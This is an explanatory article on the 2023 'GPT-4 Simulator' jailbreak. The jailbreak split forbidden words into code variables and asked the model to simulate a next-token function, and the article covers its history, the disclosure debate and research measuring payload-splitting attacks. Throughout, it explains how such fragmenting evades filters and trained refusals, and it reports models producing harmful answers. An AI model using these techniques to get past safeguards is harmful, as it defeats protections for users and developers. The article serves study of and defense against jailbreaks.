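# GPT-4 Simulator and token smuggling: the 2023 jailbreak that split forbidden words into fragments

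## Where the prompt came from and what it had to get past

GPT-4 Simulator was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, published it on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The prompt split the words most likely to cause a refusal into fragments, then asked GPT-4 to simulate a short Python function that rejoined them and continued the text. Albert credited the idea, known as token smuggling, to Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech.

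### Tokens, refusals and filters

Language models work on tokens rather than directly on letters or words. Carlini (2023) explains in *Little Bobby* that a common word usually has its own token, while a longer word breaks into a few. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot writes everything this way, including its apologies and refusals.

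OpenAI first trained GPT-4 only to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The company's launch post, *GPT-4*, warns that this "base model" may respond to a question in ways far from what the user intended. Safety training comes afterwards and builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer.

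OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an additional training signal for refusals. A copy of GPT-4 graded answers using a rubric written by humans and sometimes the prompt as well. It sorted the answers into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, a rambling refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for refusing requests for illicit advice. It also rewarded the model for answering prompts known to be harmless, because earlier versions had refused innocent questions too. More than fifty experts attacked the model before release, and OpenAI used some of their findings as extra training data.

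This training gives the model a tendency, stored across its numerical weights, to write a refusal after certain kinds of prompt. The model has no internal list of banned words to consult. A content filter is a separate program or model that checks the prompt on its way in, or the answer on its way out, and blocks some of them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the same distinction between interventions during training and the flagging of inputs and outputs afterwards. OpenAI had tools of both kinds. Its *GPT-4* system card, the safety document that came with the model, has one chart of how often the model behaved incorrectly and another of how often the Moderation API, a separate classifier, flagged its answers.

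Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing, presents token smuggling mainly as a way around blocklists, which are filters that search each message for forbidden words. GPT-4 Simulator also had to get past the model's trained refusal. Suppose a cookery site wants its chatbot not to discuss anchovies. It could block messages containing "anchovy" or train the model to decline questions about them. A user who splits the word into "anch" and "ovy" defeats the blocklist, because the full string never appears. It is much harder to predict whether the trained model would still decline, because that depends on how far its training carries over to split words.

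Albert blurs this distinction in his own posts. He announced a jailbreak that "gets around the content filters every time", and he used the same phrase when explaining how he rated jailbreaks on older models. But he was testing whether the model would answer or decline, so he most likely meant its trained refusals. He could not tell from the chat window whether a separate filter was also active. He also gave no count of attempts, so "every time" needs some caution.

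### Why the older jailbreaks stopped working

Before GPT-4, many jailbreaks relied on role play. According to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, the earliest known jailbreak for GPT models was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which told the model to play an AI not bound by OpenAI's rules. Early in 2023, Albert set up jailbreakchat.com to collect such prompts, taking some from Reddit and other forums and writing others himself. Visitors could add their own, try other people's and vote each one up or down by how well it worked (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*).

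Albert later added a "jailbreak score" beside the prompts, using his own method to measure how well each one drew out forbidden answers. He calculated the scores on GPT-3.5, before its successor GPT-4 came out, so a high score was a poor guide to what would work on the new model. The highest scorer, a role-play prompt called Evil Confidant, worked only occasionally on GPT-4 when Metz wrote about it in April.

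OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. If GPT-3.5 answered 100 such requests, GPT-4 would answer about 18. Albert paraphrased this as an 82% cut in "adversarial outputs", which comes close to treating the figure as a count of failed jailbreaks, which it is not. In its launch post, OpenAI conceded that jailbreaks still existed and said the easiest route was the system message, a standing instruction that sets the model's task and style. Only developers could write system messages at the time, so anyone attacking GPT-4 through ChatGPT had to fit the whole attack into an ordinary message.

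Albert did not believe OpenAI's 82% figure at first. Within about a day of GPT-4's release, he tested it with every jailbreak on his site, roughly 70 of them. He told his newsletter's readers in *Report #4* that only 7 worked well enough for him to call them high-quality jailbreaks. Most of the others could still produce swearing or mildly offensive jokes, but GPT-4 refused when asked for something like instructions for building a weapon. He decided that OpenAI was "pretty much on the money".

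This was one person's quick test, judged by his own standard. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, an academic study from the same spring (2023), also found GPT-4 more resistant than GPT-3.5, but put the average success rate of jailbreak attempts on GPT-4 at 87.2%. The two results are closer on the requests that mattered most to Albert. In the study's "harmful content" category, the success rate on GPT-4 was 45.2%, down 38.4% from GPT-3.5. Albert counted only prompts that worked on the most dangerous requests, and these can become much harder to jailbreak while the average across all prohibited requests stays high. His result is therefore better evidence that familiar prompts had become much less effective than that GPT-4 was hard to break in general.

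He wrote that jailbreakers could therefore no longer turn out one variation after another, and would have to think about how the model worked and the assumptions behind it. In similar comments to Vice, Albert said that role play no longer worked on GPT-4, and Kumar said that the model now gave diplomatic replies where its predecessor had given harmful ones.

### From a Reddit post to Albert's thread

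The idea of smuggling words past a model in pieces was older than GPT-4. Learn Prompting credits a Reddit user, u/Nin_kat, with introducing it in a post titled "New jailbreak based on virtual functions - smuggle illegal tokens to the backend". A virtual function here is one that the model only pretends to run. Wei and colleagues cite the same post for the term "token smuggling" and treat it as another name for the payload splitting that Kang and colleagues described in a 2023 paper.

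Both sources date the post only to 2023. Reddit numbers its posts in sequence, and the number in this post's URL suggests it was published in early February, more than a month before GPT-4 came out. If that inferred date is right, the post originally targeted ChatGPT's older models.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March. Albert wrote up his test of the 70 prompts on Wednesday night and sent it out on Thursday under the headline "GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks". A few hours later he announced on Twitter that he had helped to create the first jailbreak to beat the new model. In the same post he gave "credit to @vaibhavk97 for the idea", using Kumar's Twitter name, and said he had generalized it so that it worked on ChatGPT. Albert's adaptation was the version that became famous. Neither his newsletter nor Vice's article mentions u/Nin_kat, and it is unclear whether Kumar had read the Reddit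 post or came up with something similar on his own.

The accounts also disagree about when Kumar had the idea. Vice, which interviewed him, reports that he came up with the jailbreak less than two days after GPT-4's release, when he realized he could hide a malicious prompt behind code. But Albert (2023) wrote in *Report #5*, a week after the thread, that Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about the jailbreak "weeks prior" to its publication. The accounts cannot both be true of the same prompt, because GPT-4 had been out for only two days when Albert posted the thread.

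Perhaps Kumar found the method on an earlier model, tried to report it, and then reworked it for GPT-4. The Reddit post makes this plausible, since it suggests that the technique was already circulating in February, but nobody involved has described events that way. Albert mentions the attempted warning in brackets while defending himself for not having warned OpenAI, so he had some reason to stress it. Vice may have confused the general idea with the prompt that Kumar built for GPT-4. The date and content of the attempted warning remain uncertain.

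### The argument over publishing

Albert counted more than 1.4 million views of the announcement, which also reached fourth place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. His newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers in a week, up from 414 the week before, and he soon offered a "token smugglers" hat to readers who referred six friends. He wrote that most replies were encouraging, but that a few people asked why he had done it and some asked why he had not gone to OpenAI first.

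He gave three reasons for publishing. He thought a thousand people writing jailbreaks would discover more kinds of attack than ten researchers would, and that it was better to find the weaknesses now than in five years, in a far more powerful model. He also wanted to expose the biases that OpenAI had added in fine-tuning, by showing the base model underneath. Finally, he thought jailbreaks were flashy enough to draw people from outside the field into a debate about AI.

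The case for numbers had support from one of OpenAI's own testers. Aviv Ovadya, whom OpenAI had engaged to attack GPT-4 before its release, called such work incredibly important but said he was increasingly concerned that it was "far from sufficient".

Albert's other two reasons are weaker defences of this particular release. A jailbroken GPT-4 is still the fine-tuned model, so what it writes is only indirect evidence about the base model. The release would have drawn public attention just as readily if OpenAI had received a few weeks' notice.

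On notifying OpenAI, Albert said the company already knew about many of these weaknesses, and he pointed to Kumar's earlier attempt to reach it. He agreed that people should confidentially report flaws that expose users' private data, but denied that a jailbreak was comparable. He told Vice that the problem was a future in which AI companies settled their models' values behind closed doors, not GPT-4 "saying bad words" or giving terrible hacking instructions. That plays down what the technique could do. Kumar's prompts had also drawn detailed self-harm content from GPT-4, which could already harm readers at risk without a more capable model.

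Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, publicly welcomed red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme. Metz reports that Brockman was sharing one of Albert's jailbreak posts, but doesn't identify which. Brockman's post may predate the announcement of GPT-4 Simulator, although people have read it as a reply to that jailbreak. In the copies that Albert reproduced, Brockman's post is timed 6:19 PM on 16 March and Albert's announcement 10:04 PM. If both times are in the same time zone, Brockman was welcoming public testing in general, before Albert announced GPT-4 Simulator.

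The argument for telling the developer first is that anyone can use a published prompt, for any purpose, until the developer responds. Wei and colleagues did this a few months later, sending preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, before submitting their paper and coordinating with both companies before its release. The paper explained why the attacks worked but left out the exact prompts for the strongest ones. Wei and colleagues still agreed with much of Albert's case, defending open discussion of weaknesses as vital to building sturdier systems.

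Not everyone has since kept Albert's distinction between jailbreaks and real security flaws. In January 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, issued a numbered notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, about a ChatGPT jailbreak known as "Time Bandit".

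## How the fragments and the simulated function worked

GPT-4 Simulator looked like a small programming exercise. It stored fragments of the request's sensitive words in variables. It also had functions, which take an input and return an output, written in the style of the programming language Python. The prompt described one of them as a language model that predicts the next token. Finally, the prompt called a parent function, which used the others, and asked GPT-4 for its output, which was the answer to the forbidden request.

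### What happens to a split word

Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot never to discuss umbrellas and also installs a filter that blocks any incoming message containing the word "umbrella". If a customer asks how to fold an umbrella, the filter blocks the message before the model can process it.

The customer then tries again with "umb" in one variable and "rella" in another, using the variables' names in place of the word. Quotation marks and other code now separate the two fragments, so the filter finds no match, as with the split "anchovy", and the message goes through.

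The model's training text included a lot of code, in which a plus sign between two strings joins them, so the model can infer that the two variables together spell "umbrella". It might infer this even without the plus sign, since hardly any other English word starts with "umb" and ends with "rella". If the rest of the message is about rain and folding, that narrows the possibilities further.

The person writing the prompt doesn't have to split a word where the model's software would. If "umbrella" has its own token, the split message contains tokens for shorter pieces instead, and the software may well divide "rella" again. "Token smuggling" is therefore a slightly loose name, since the writer cuts between letters, usually without knowing where the token boundaries are.

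The whole word appears as text only in the reply, if at all. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology news outlet that described the jailbreak two days after Albert posted it, wrote that GPT doesn't piece the broken-up tokens together until after it has started its output. This is right about the visible text but probably wrong, or at least unproven, about the model's internal processing. Suppose the reply begins "Hold the handle and shake off the water". The model could hardly have produced those words without first identifying what the customer was asking about, so it must have joined some of the fragments while processing the message. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4 to find out when this happened.

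A reply like that one never uses the word, so it would get through even if the shop also searched outgoing messages for "umbrella". That search would still catch any reply that did contain "umbrella", because splitting a word in the question doesn't hide it in the answer.

### A function that never runs

The fragments hid the forbidden word, and the functions changed the form of the request. In the umbrella example, the customer asks what a function would print if given the opening of a sentence about folding an umbrella, instead of asking directly how to fold one. According to the prompt, the function predicts one token after another, as a language model does, so it would print the rest of the sentence, which is the folding instructions.

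No code ran at any point. GPT-4 treated the code as more text and wrote what the program would print if it existed. ChatGPT could not execute Python when Albert published the prompt. A week later, on 23 March, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced add-ons that would let the chatbot "run computations", and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that one of them gave it access to a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code. An interpreter would have been little use here, because it could have joined "umb" to "rella" but could not have executed a language model that existed only as a description.

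To write down what an imaginary language model would print about umbrellas, GPT-4 had to produce the text about umbrellas, just as someone has to multiply 17 by 23 to write down what a calculator would show. This isn't true of every simulation, since a simulated oven doesn't bake bread. A user can follow instructions just as well whether the chatbot presents them as its own advice or as the output of a function.

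GPT-4 itself predicts one token after another, so a function that did the same was unusually easy for it to imitate. In a simpler version of the method that Kumar described to Vice, the user asks for help with some code and then for a sample of the code's output, and the model writes the harmful text as that sample. He said that once the system starts on the code, it is "smart enough to make the right assumptions".

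The method relies on the model to simulate code, which is also a weakness. An interpreter joins two strings the same way every time, but a model predicts the result, so it can join the fragments incorrectly or lose track of which variable held what. It can also correct mistakes that would stop a real program, such as a missing bracket or a misspelt name.

### Language models as programs

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023), posted on 11 February, described most of these elements a month before GPT-4 came out. It argued that as models get better at following instructions, they behave more like ordinary computer programs. If so, attacks that security researchers have known for years should also work on language models.

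Their starting point was return-oriented programming, an attack in which an intruder takes control of the order in which a computer executes its instructions. The intruder then chains together short pieces of code that are already in the machine's memory, known as gadgets, until they do something harmful. Kang and colleagues suggested that language models have gadgets as well, and listed four:

- **Joining strings.** The model can put "umb" and "rella" together.
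- **Assigning variables.** The model can treat a letter or name as standing for "umb" for the rest of the conversation.
- **Following steps in sequence.** The model can join the strings first and then answer the question they form.
- **Branching.** The model can do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, such as discussing umbrellas if a string contains "rain" and sun hats otherwise.

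They demonstrated the first three with a harmless prompt. They stored "Write a Twitter thread" in one variable and "on inflation" in another, then told ChatGPT to write down the combined string and answer it. In this case, ChatGPT wrote out the full request before producing the thread, much as Pirate Wires described.

In the branching example, the prompt tells the model to check whether a string contains "eggs" and, if so, to join it to another string. The prompt puts the two strings in the wrong order, so a real program would produce "the price of eggsWrite a reddit post about". Kang and colleagues omit ChatGPT's response for brevity. If ChatGPT did write a sensible post about egg prices, it was guessing what the user meant, which is helpful but is not what a program would do. The comparison with programs is a better description of what models can do than of how they do it.

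Splitting needs only the first three abilities. Kang and colleagues compare it to a malware technique. Security software often looks for known patterns in a file, so attackers sometimes break the harmful part, the payload, into smaller pieces. The software doesn't detect any piece on its own, and the pieces are reassembled only on the target machine. With a language model, the attacker puts the pieces in a single prompt and the model reassembles them.

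Kang and colleagues also compare the method to attacks that hide code in the part of a program's memory meant for data, then force the program to execute it. In the umbrella example, "umb" and "rella" are stored as data in two variables and become part of a request only when a later line uses them. They therefore call the method "code injection/payload splitting", or "indirection" in their results.

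### The test against OpenAI's defences

To test the method, Kang and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake enthusiasm for products. They tried each scenario as a plain request, then with each of three attacks. The attacks were splitting, obfuscation (misspelling sensitive terms or replacing them with synonyms) and virtualization (building up a fictional situation over several prompts).

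Kang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if OpenAI's input filter flagged the prompt, its output filter flagged the answer, or the model returned something useless, such as a refusal. They report percentages for each category, which can be converted into counts because every category had five scenarios.

| Category | Plain request got through | Split request got through |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
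| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Scams | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Product promotion | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

OpenAI's defences stopped all ten plain requests in the first two categories and two of the phishing ones, 12 in total. The other 13 needed no attack, so they can't show whether splitting helps. Kang and colleagues report a 92% success rate for splitting on the scenarios that the defences had stopped. This fits 11 of 12 (91.7%), which means the one phishing scenario where splitting failed was one of the two stopped in plain form.

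Twelve scenarios is a very small sample, and one more failure would have lowered the rate to 83%. Even if the scenarios had been independent random draws, a standard 95% confidence interval for 11 successes out of 12 would run from about 62% to nearly 100%. But Kang and colleagues chose the scenarios themselves and used a shared template for each kind of text, so the five conspiracy scenarios, for example, were close to five runs of one prompt. They also had several tries at writing each prompt, though always fewer than ten.

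The test shows that splitting could get past OpenAI's defences at the time, on requests they would otherwise have stopped. It can't show how often splitting would work in general. It also doesn't establish that splitting was less effective than the other two attacks, which succeeded in all 25 scenarios, because the difference comes from a single phishing request.

It is also hard to tell from the 92% figure whether splitting got past a separate filter or the model's own refusal. A plain request might have run into either or both, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them. This matters a good deal for GPT-4 Simulator, which mainly had to overcome a trained refusal. The experiment also came before GPT-4, so it didn't test the newer model's training.

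In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues measured the quality of the output by asking people to rate scam emails from several models on a five-point scale, with three ratings per email. ChatGPT's opening emails averaged 4.42 for how convincing they were, against 1.94 for GPT2-XL, a much older model. Attack prompts evidently did not stop ChatGPT from writing persuasive text. But the researchers compared models rather than split and unsplit requests, so the ratings do not show whether splitting itself reduced quality.

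### One technique with several names

GPT-4 Simulator split individual words, while the main example in Kang and colleagues' paper splits a request between words. That example divides a request for a scam email into three phrases and lists them out of order, but leaves every word whole. Splitting the umbrella question this way might separate "explain how to" from "fold an umbrella", but the shop's filter would still find "umbrella" and block the message. Cutting between words can help against a filter that judges what a request means as a whole, but not against a search for one forbidden word.

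Splitting a request did not always get it past the input filter. Kang and colleagues describe one split request that the filter caught and a revised version that got through. In the revision, they cut a sensitive abbreviation in two and misspelt another term. They also changed some of the wording, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference.

The two prompts also asked the model to imagine different things. Kang and colleagues invented a language model with no special filtering and asked ChatGPT for an example of what it would return when given the joined string. This resembles role-play jailbreaks such as DAN. GPT-4 Simulator instead described how a language model works, one token at a time. Since Albert had found that role play mostly failed on GPT-4, the more technical framing may have helped, although nobody seems to have compared the two on the same requests.

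The jailbreak in u/Nin_kat's Reddit post and the attack described by Kang and colleagues share the important step of asking for the output of an imaginary system that has received a request in pieces. The two probably began separately. Kang and colleagues disclosed their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023, about a month before the likely date of the Reddit post, and their paper does not cite the post.

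Later writers mostly merged the names "payload splitting" and "token smuggling". Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, analysed more than 600,000 prompts from a competition in which people tried to make language models disobey their instructions. They removed duplicates from their list of attack types, and gave these two terms as an example of ones that are "similarly defined". Their combined entry covers any attack that splits the input into parts and gets the model to combine and use them, so the parts can be whole phrases or pieces of words.

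NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, also treats the names as synonyms in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but defines the technique as breaking sensitive words into substrings. Wei and colleagues used almost the same definition in 2023, and their automated version of payload splitting first had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request. So although Kang and colleagues introduced the name "payload splitting" with an example made of whole phrases, it now often refers to splitting words, as GPT-4 Simulator did.

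In *Payload Splitting*, Schulhoff uses a more exact term for cutting up a single word, "fragmentation concatenation attack". The example is a filter that bans the word "PWNED", hacker slang for "defeated". The user supplies the five letters separately and asks the model to join them. The term describes GPT-4 Simulator's fragments well, but it is long, and Albert was already calling his prompt "the token smuggling jailbreak" a week after he published it.

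A further variant leaves out part of the word. The customer in the shop could write "umbre" and ask the chatbot to finish the word before using it. A detection program that tried joining the strings in a message would eventually find the word from "umb" and "rella", but it couldn't find it from "umbre" this way because the last three letters are missing. The model has to supply them from its knowledge of English.

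The HackAPrompt list by Schulhoff and colleagues separates this "fill in the blank" attack from token smuggling, a name it credits to u/Nin_kat. But in the simplified version of u/Nin_kat's original attack on Learn Prompting, a site Schulhoff founded, the model completes a partial word. If that version is faithful, the first attack called token smuggling belongs under "fill in the blank" in the HackAPrompt list. Learn Prompting also describes token smuggling as "roughly the same as obfuscation", which would include misspellings and encoded text.

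The term "token smuggling" has continued to broaden. The documentation for garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, uses it for several ways of disguising words. One of garak's tests uses an imaginary function that predicts a missing word, similar to the functions of 2023. For example, it fills the blank in "Bees like ___" with "honey". Other tests swap ordinary letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, so "umbrella" with a Cyrillic "а" at the end would count as token smuggling even though the word isn't split.

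## Why safety training missed the rejoined request

GPT-4 could work out what a split request meant, yet it often complied with requests it would have refused in plain English. Albert, Kumar, and Wei and colleagues each explained this differently, and later research offers ways to test their explanations.

### Three explanations

Albert thought the attack worked because of when the forbidden phrase appeared. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a podcast interview from about four weeks after GPT-4's release, he said he had suspected that the model or an extra filter recognized forbidden phrases in a prompt and defaulted to an apology. Splitting a phrase would prevent this if GPT-4 joined the fragments only in its output. By then it was "game over", he said, because a language model builds on what it has already written. Pirate Wires had given the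 same account of the timing in March. If Albert was right, an intact forbidden phrase in the prompt should cause a refusal, and the attack should fail if the model answers without first writing out the rejoined phrase.

Kumar thought the programming task mattered more. He told Vice that the model was "trying to be helpful in solving the code issue" and produced hateful text in the process. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some prompts make the first two aims conflict with the third. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. If this conflict was the main cause, the same programming task should work nearly as well with the forbidden word left whole.

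Wei and colleagues classify word splitting as a case of mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to read many forms of request that it has never learned to refuse. It can understand "umb" plus "rella", but its safety training probably contained few or no requests written that way. If this was the main cause, splitting should work only on models that can rejoin the fragments, other disguises that keep the meaning should also work, and the model should refuse the same request in plain English.

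Albert had reasoned similarly about a different jailbreak. He had read that most of GPT's training text was in English and wondered whether OpenAI had done less fine-tuning in Greek.

More than one explanation could be true. Albert's idea that a model builds on its own words overlaps with competing objectives, because models learn to continue text during pretraining. A single prompt can also belong to both of Wei and colleagues' categories, though researchers still use them to sort jailbreaks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

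### The test on three models

Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting 32 harmful requests. They took half of the requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and adapted the other half from Anthropic's attacks on its own models. The developers had used such examples to inform safety training, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse these requests.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo between 26 April and 1 May 2023, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 between 2 and 6 May. To limit random variation, they set the models to always output the most probable next token. They labelled every answer by hand. An answer counted as harmful if it contained harmful content and addressed the original request. It counted as unclear if the model neither refused nor gave such an answer, for example because it had misunderstood the question.

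The table compares the results for their automated payload splitting with those for the same requests in plain form. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and form of request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 1 (3%) | 30 (94%) | 1 (3%) |
| GPT-4, split | 11 (34%) | 12 (38%) | 9 (28%) |
| Claude v1.3, plain | 0 (0%) | 32 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
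| Claude v1.3, split | 19 (59%) | 8 (25%) | 5 (16%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | 1 (3%) | 31 (97%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, split | 3 (9%) | 17 (53%) | 12 (38%) |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 32 requests. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for harmful answers to split requests would be about 19% to 53% on GPT-4, 41% to 76% on Claude and 2% to 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Splitting clearly made a difference on GPT-4 and Claude. The rise from one harmful answer to three on GPT-3.5 Turbo could easily be chance, and the gap between GPT-4 and Claude could be too.

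The weakest of the three models was therefore the hardest to attack this way. Wei and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand complex inputs, and that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough. Their clearest evidence comes from Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When they encoded the requests and asked for encoded answers, 29 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 32 responses were unclear, compared with none of GPT-4's.

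The evidence on splitting is less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 12 unclear responses, only three more than GPT-4. Excluding unclear responses, it refused 17 times out of 20, while GPT-4 refused 12 times out of 23. A model that refuses has usually detected something objectionable, perhaps by joining the fragments or perhaps from the words left whole, so failure to read the request can explain only part of the difference between the two models.

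Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues tried four role-play prompts from Albert's site. Three drew no harmful answers from Claude, and the fourth drew them on three of 32 requests, although the paper's text gives the rate for all four prompts as 0%. Claude even refused to name the mythical horse with a horn under these prompts, which suggests that it was reacting to the role play itself. Splitting still worked on 19 requests, so the attack didn't need a persona. Anthropic's training covered one unusual form of request but didn't protect the model against another, as mismatched generalization predicts.

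On GPT-4, by contrast, three of the four role-play prompts did better than splitting, and the best of them, AIM, drew harmful answers to 24 of the 32 requests. Role play therefore still worked on GPT-4, contrary to what Albert told Vice in March, although Evil Confidant, the top scorer on his site, failed on all 32.

### What the test leaves out

Wei and colleagues tested a version of Kang and colleagues' method, not GPT-4 Simulator. The two methods are related. Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that he combined ideas from a paper on payload splitting with a jailbreak Kumar had written for Bing, Microsoft's chatbot. (The Bing jailbreak may also be what Kumar tried to report to OpenAI "weeks prior" to Albert's thread.) But Wei and colleagues' prompt didn't ask the model to simulate a function that predicts tokens, so their figures don't measure how much this part of GPT-4 Simulator helped.

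They also picked four prompts from Albert's site by votes and jailbreak score, but GPT-4 Simulator was not among them. Albert's own scores came from GPT-3.5, so they don't measure how well the prompt worked on GPT-4. He said in the interview that he posted only jailbreaks that had gotten answers to his most extreme questions. This is evidence that GPT-4 Simulator could work, but it doesn't show how often.

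The other difficulty is that splitting was only one part of Wei and colleagues' prompt. The prompt also included a harmless worked example about the moons of Jupiter and told the model how to begin its answer. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to test the same prompt with whole words, and the split words without the rest of the prompt. They made such comparisons for several other attacks, but not for splitting.

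Two comparisons show that competing objectives were a weakness in GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests when told to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, but to only 2 when told to begin with "Hello!" It gave harmful answers to 8 when given rules against common ways of refusing, and to none when those rules were reversed. The instructions around a split request could therefore have helped it succeed.

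The surrounding instructions are less likely to account for the result on Claude. The enthusiastic opening drew no harmful answers from that model and the rules against refusing drew 5, compared with 19 for splitting. If the instructions had caused most of the harmful answers, attacks that relied on instructions alone should have worked better on Claude.

The Base64 comparisons suggest, though, that the unusual form of a request doesn't fully explain why these attacks work. Encoding only the question drew 3 harmful answers from GPT-4 and none from Claude, even though both models could often read the encoded text. Encoding both the question and the answer drew 11 from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude. The effect of splitting words may likewise depend on the rest of the prompt.

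### How useful the answers were

Wei and colleagues did not grade the harmful answers for quality or accuracy, but they remarked that the answers often seemed informative. Albert, however, said that jailbreaks on GPT-4 tended to produce "default bad responses" without much detail, whereas Claude's answers were sometimes specific enough to shock him.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed to measure this difference. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets a score from 0 to 1, the average of ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. A vague or incoherent answer therefore scores little better than a refusal.

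They tried 17 jailbreak methods, including techniques from Kang and colleagues and from Wei and colleagues. Few of them worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, an open model from Meta, so the researchers added a model without safety training to get enough harmful answers to study. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released three months after Albert's thread, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-4 Simulator worked in March.

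Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that got past safety training tended to make the model less capable. Older methods of counting successes did not detect this loss. One only searched each answer for typical refusal phrases, and its scores averaged 0.48 higher than those of human judges.

Tests of splitting are prone to the same error. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried it on four open models with 352 harmful requests, and automated judges rated it successful 67% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. On reading the answers, the researchers found that two of the models, including the one with the 85% rate, had often just repeated the question. Wei and colleagues, who labelled answers by hand, should have caught empty answers like these, but they would still have counted a vague harmful answer the same as a detailed one.

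*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many attacks based on mismatched generalization produced poorer answers than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because models find it hard to work in ciphers and less common languages. It warns that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at those tasks.

### When the model joins the fragments

By the time of the podcast interview, Albert already doubted his timing theory. He said it was "kind of being disproven" by other jailbreaks that contained the whole forbidden phrase and still worked. In one of these, a villain in a story starts to explain his plan, and GPT-4 is left to continue the text.

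Wei and colleagues' experiment also counts against the theory. Their prompt had GPT-4 answer directly, without writing out the rejoined request, and it still gave harmful answers. Writing out the request also wasn't enough to make GPT-4 comply. In one example they published, it decoded a Base64 request about money laundering, wrote it out in full in plain English, and then refused to help.

Research on the internals of language models suggests that joining can happen much earlier. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a set of numbers that represents the results computed so far. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally a single token into two to five pieces and fed the pieces to Llama 2. At each layer, they checked whether the numbers for the last piece most closely matched the original word. For "cats",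 split into "ca" and "ts", they looked for "cats" at the position of "ts".

They found the original word in at least one layer for 93.2% of the split words. The best single layer, the 15th, recovered more than 80%. Three other open models showed a similar trend. The model does this while reading the prompt, before it produces any output. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the process in twelve models, using words that the model's own tokenizer splits into several tokens. The process took one to five layers in some models and five to ten in others, depending on how the model keeps track of word order.

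These experiments used small open models and pieces that sat next to each other. In GPT-4 Simulator, code separated the fragments, so GPT-4 had to find what each variable stood for before it could combine them. This is harder and may use different parts of the model. The research shows that a language model can recognize a word without writing it first, but it doesn't show exactly when GPT-4 recognized the words in this jailbreak.

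### The same request in another form

If GPT-4 could recognize the rejoined word early on, something else must explain why it did not refuse. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) isolated one possible cause by changing the tokens of a request without changing its text. Llama 3, for example, normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin".

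The researchers first gave three open models 15 multiple-choice questions with unusual token boundaries. Accuracy fell gradually as the boundaries moved further from the normal ones, so the models still understood slightly altered text well. The researchers then altered harmful requests in the same way and graded the answers with Souly and colleagues' benchmark. On one standard set of requests, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28. Scores also rose for the other two models, and on two further sets of requests.

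This attack used no programming task or persona and left the forbidden words intact in the text, so it is the clearest evidence that an unfamiliar form can weaken refusals without any competing instruction. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the small scale of safety training. Pretraining uses enough text for the model to learn what a word means even when its tokens are unusual, but safety training uses far less and teaches refusals mainly for the usual tokens.

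The comparison with GPT-4 Simulator is inexact. Geh and colleagues searched for token boundaries that favoured a harmful answer, so their scores don't show the effect of a typical change in boundaries. Their attack also needs direct control over the tokens, which nobody typing into ChatGPT had. Albert's fragments changed both the tokens and the visible text.

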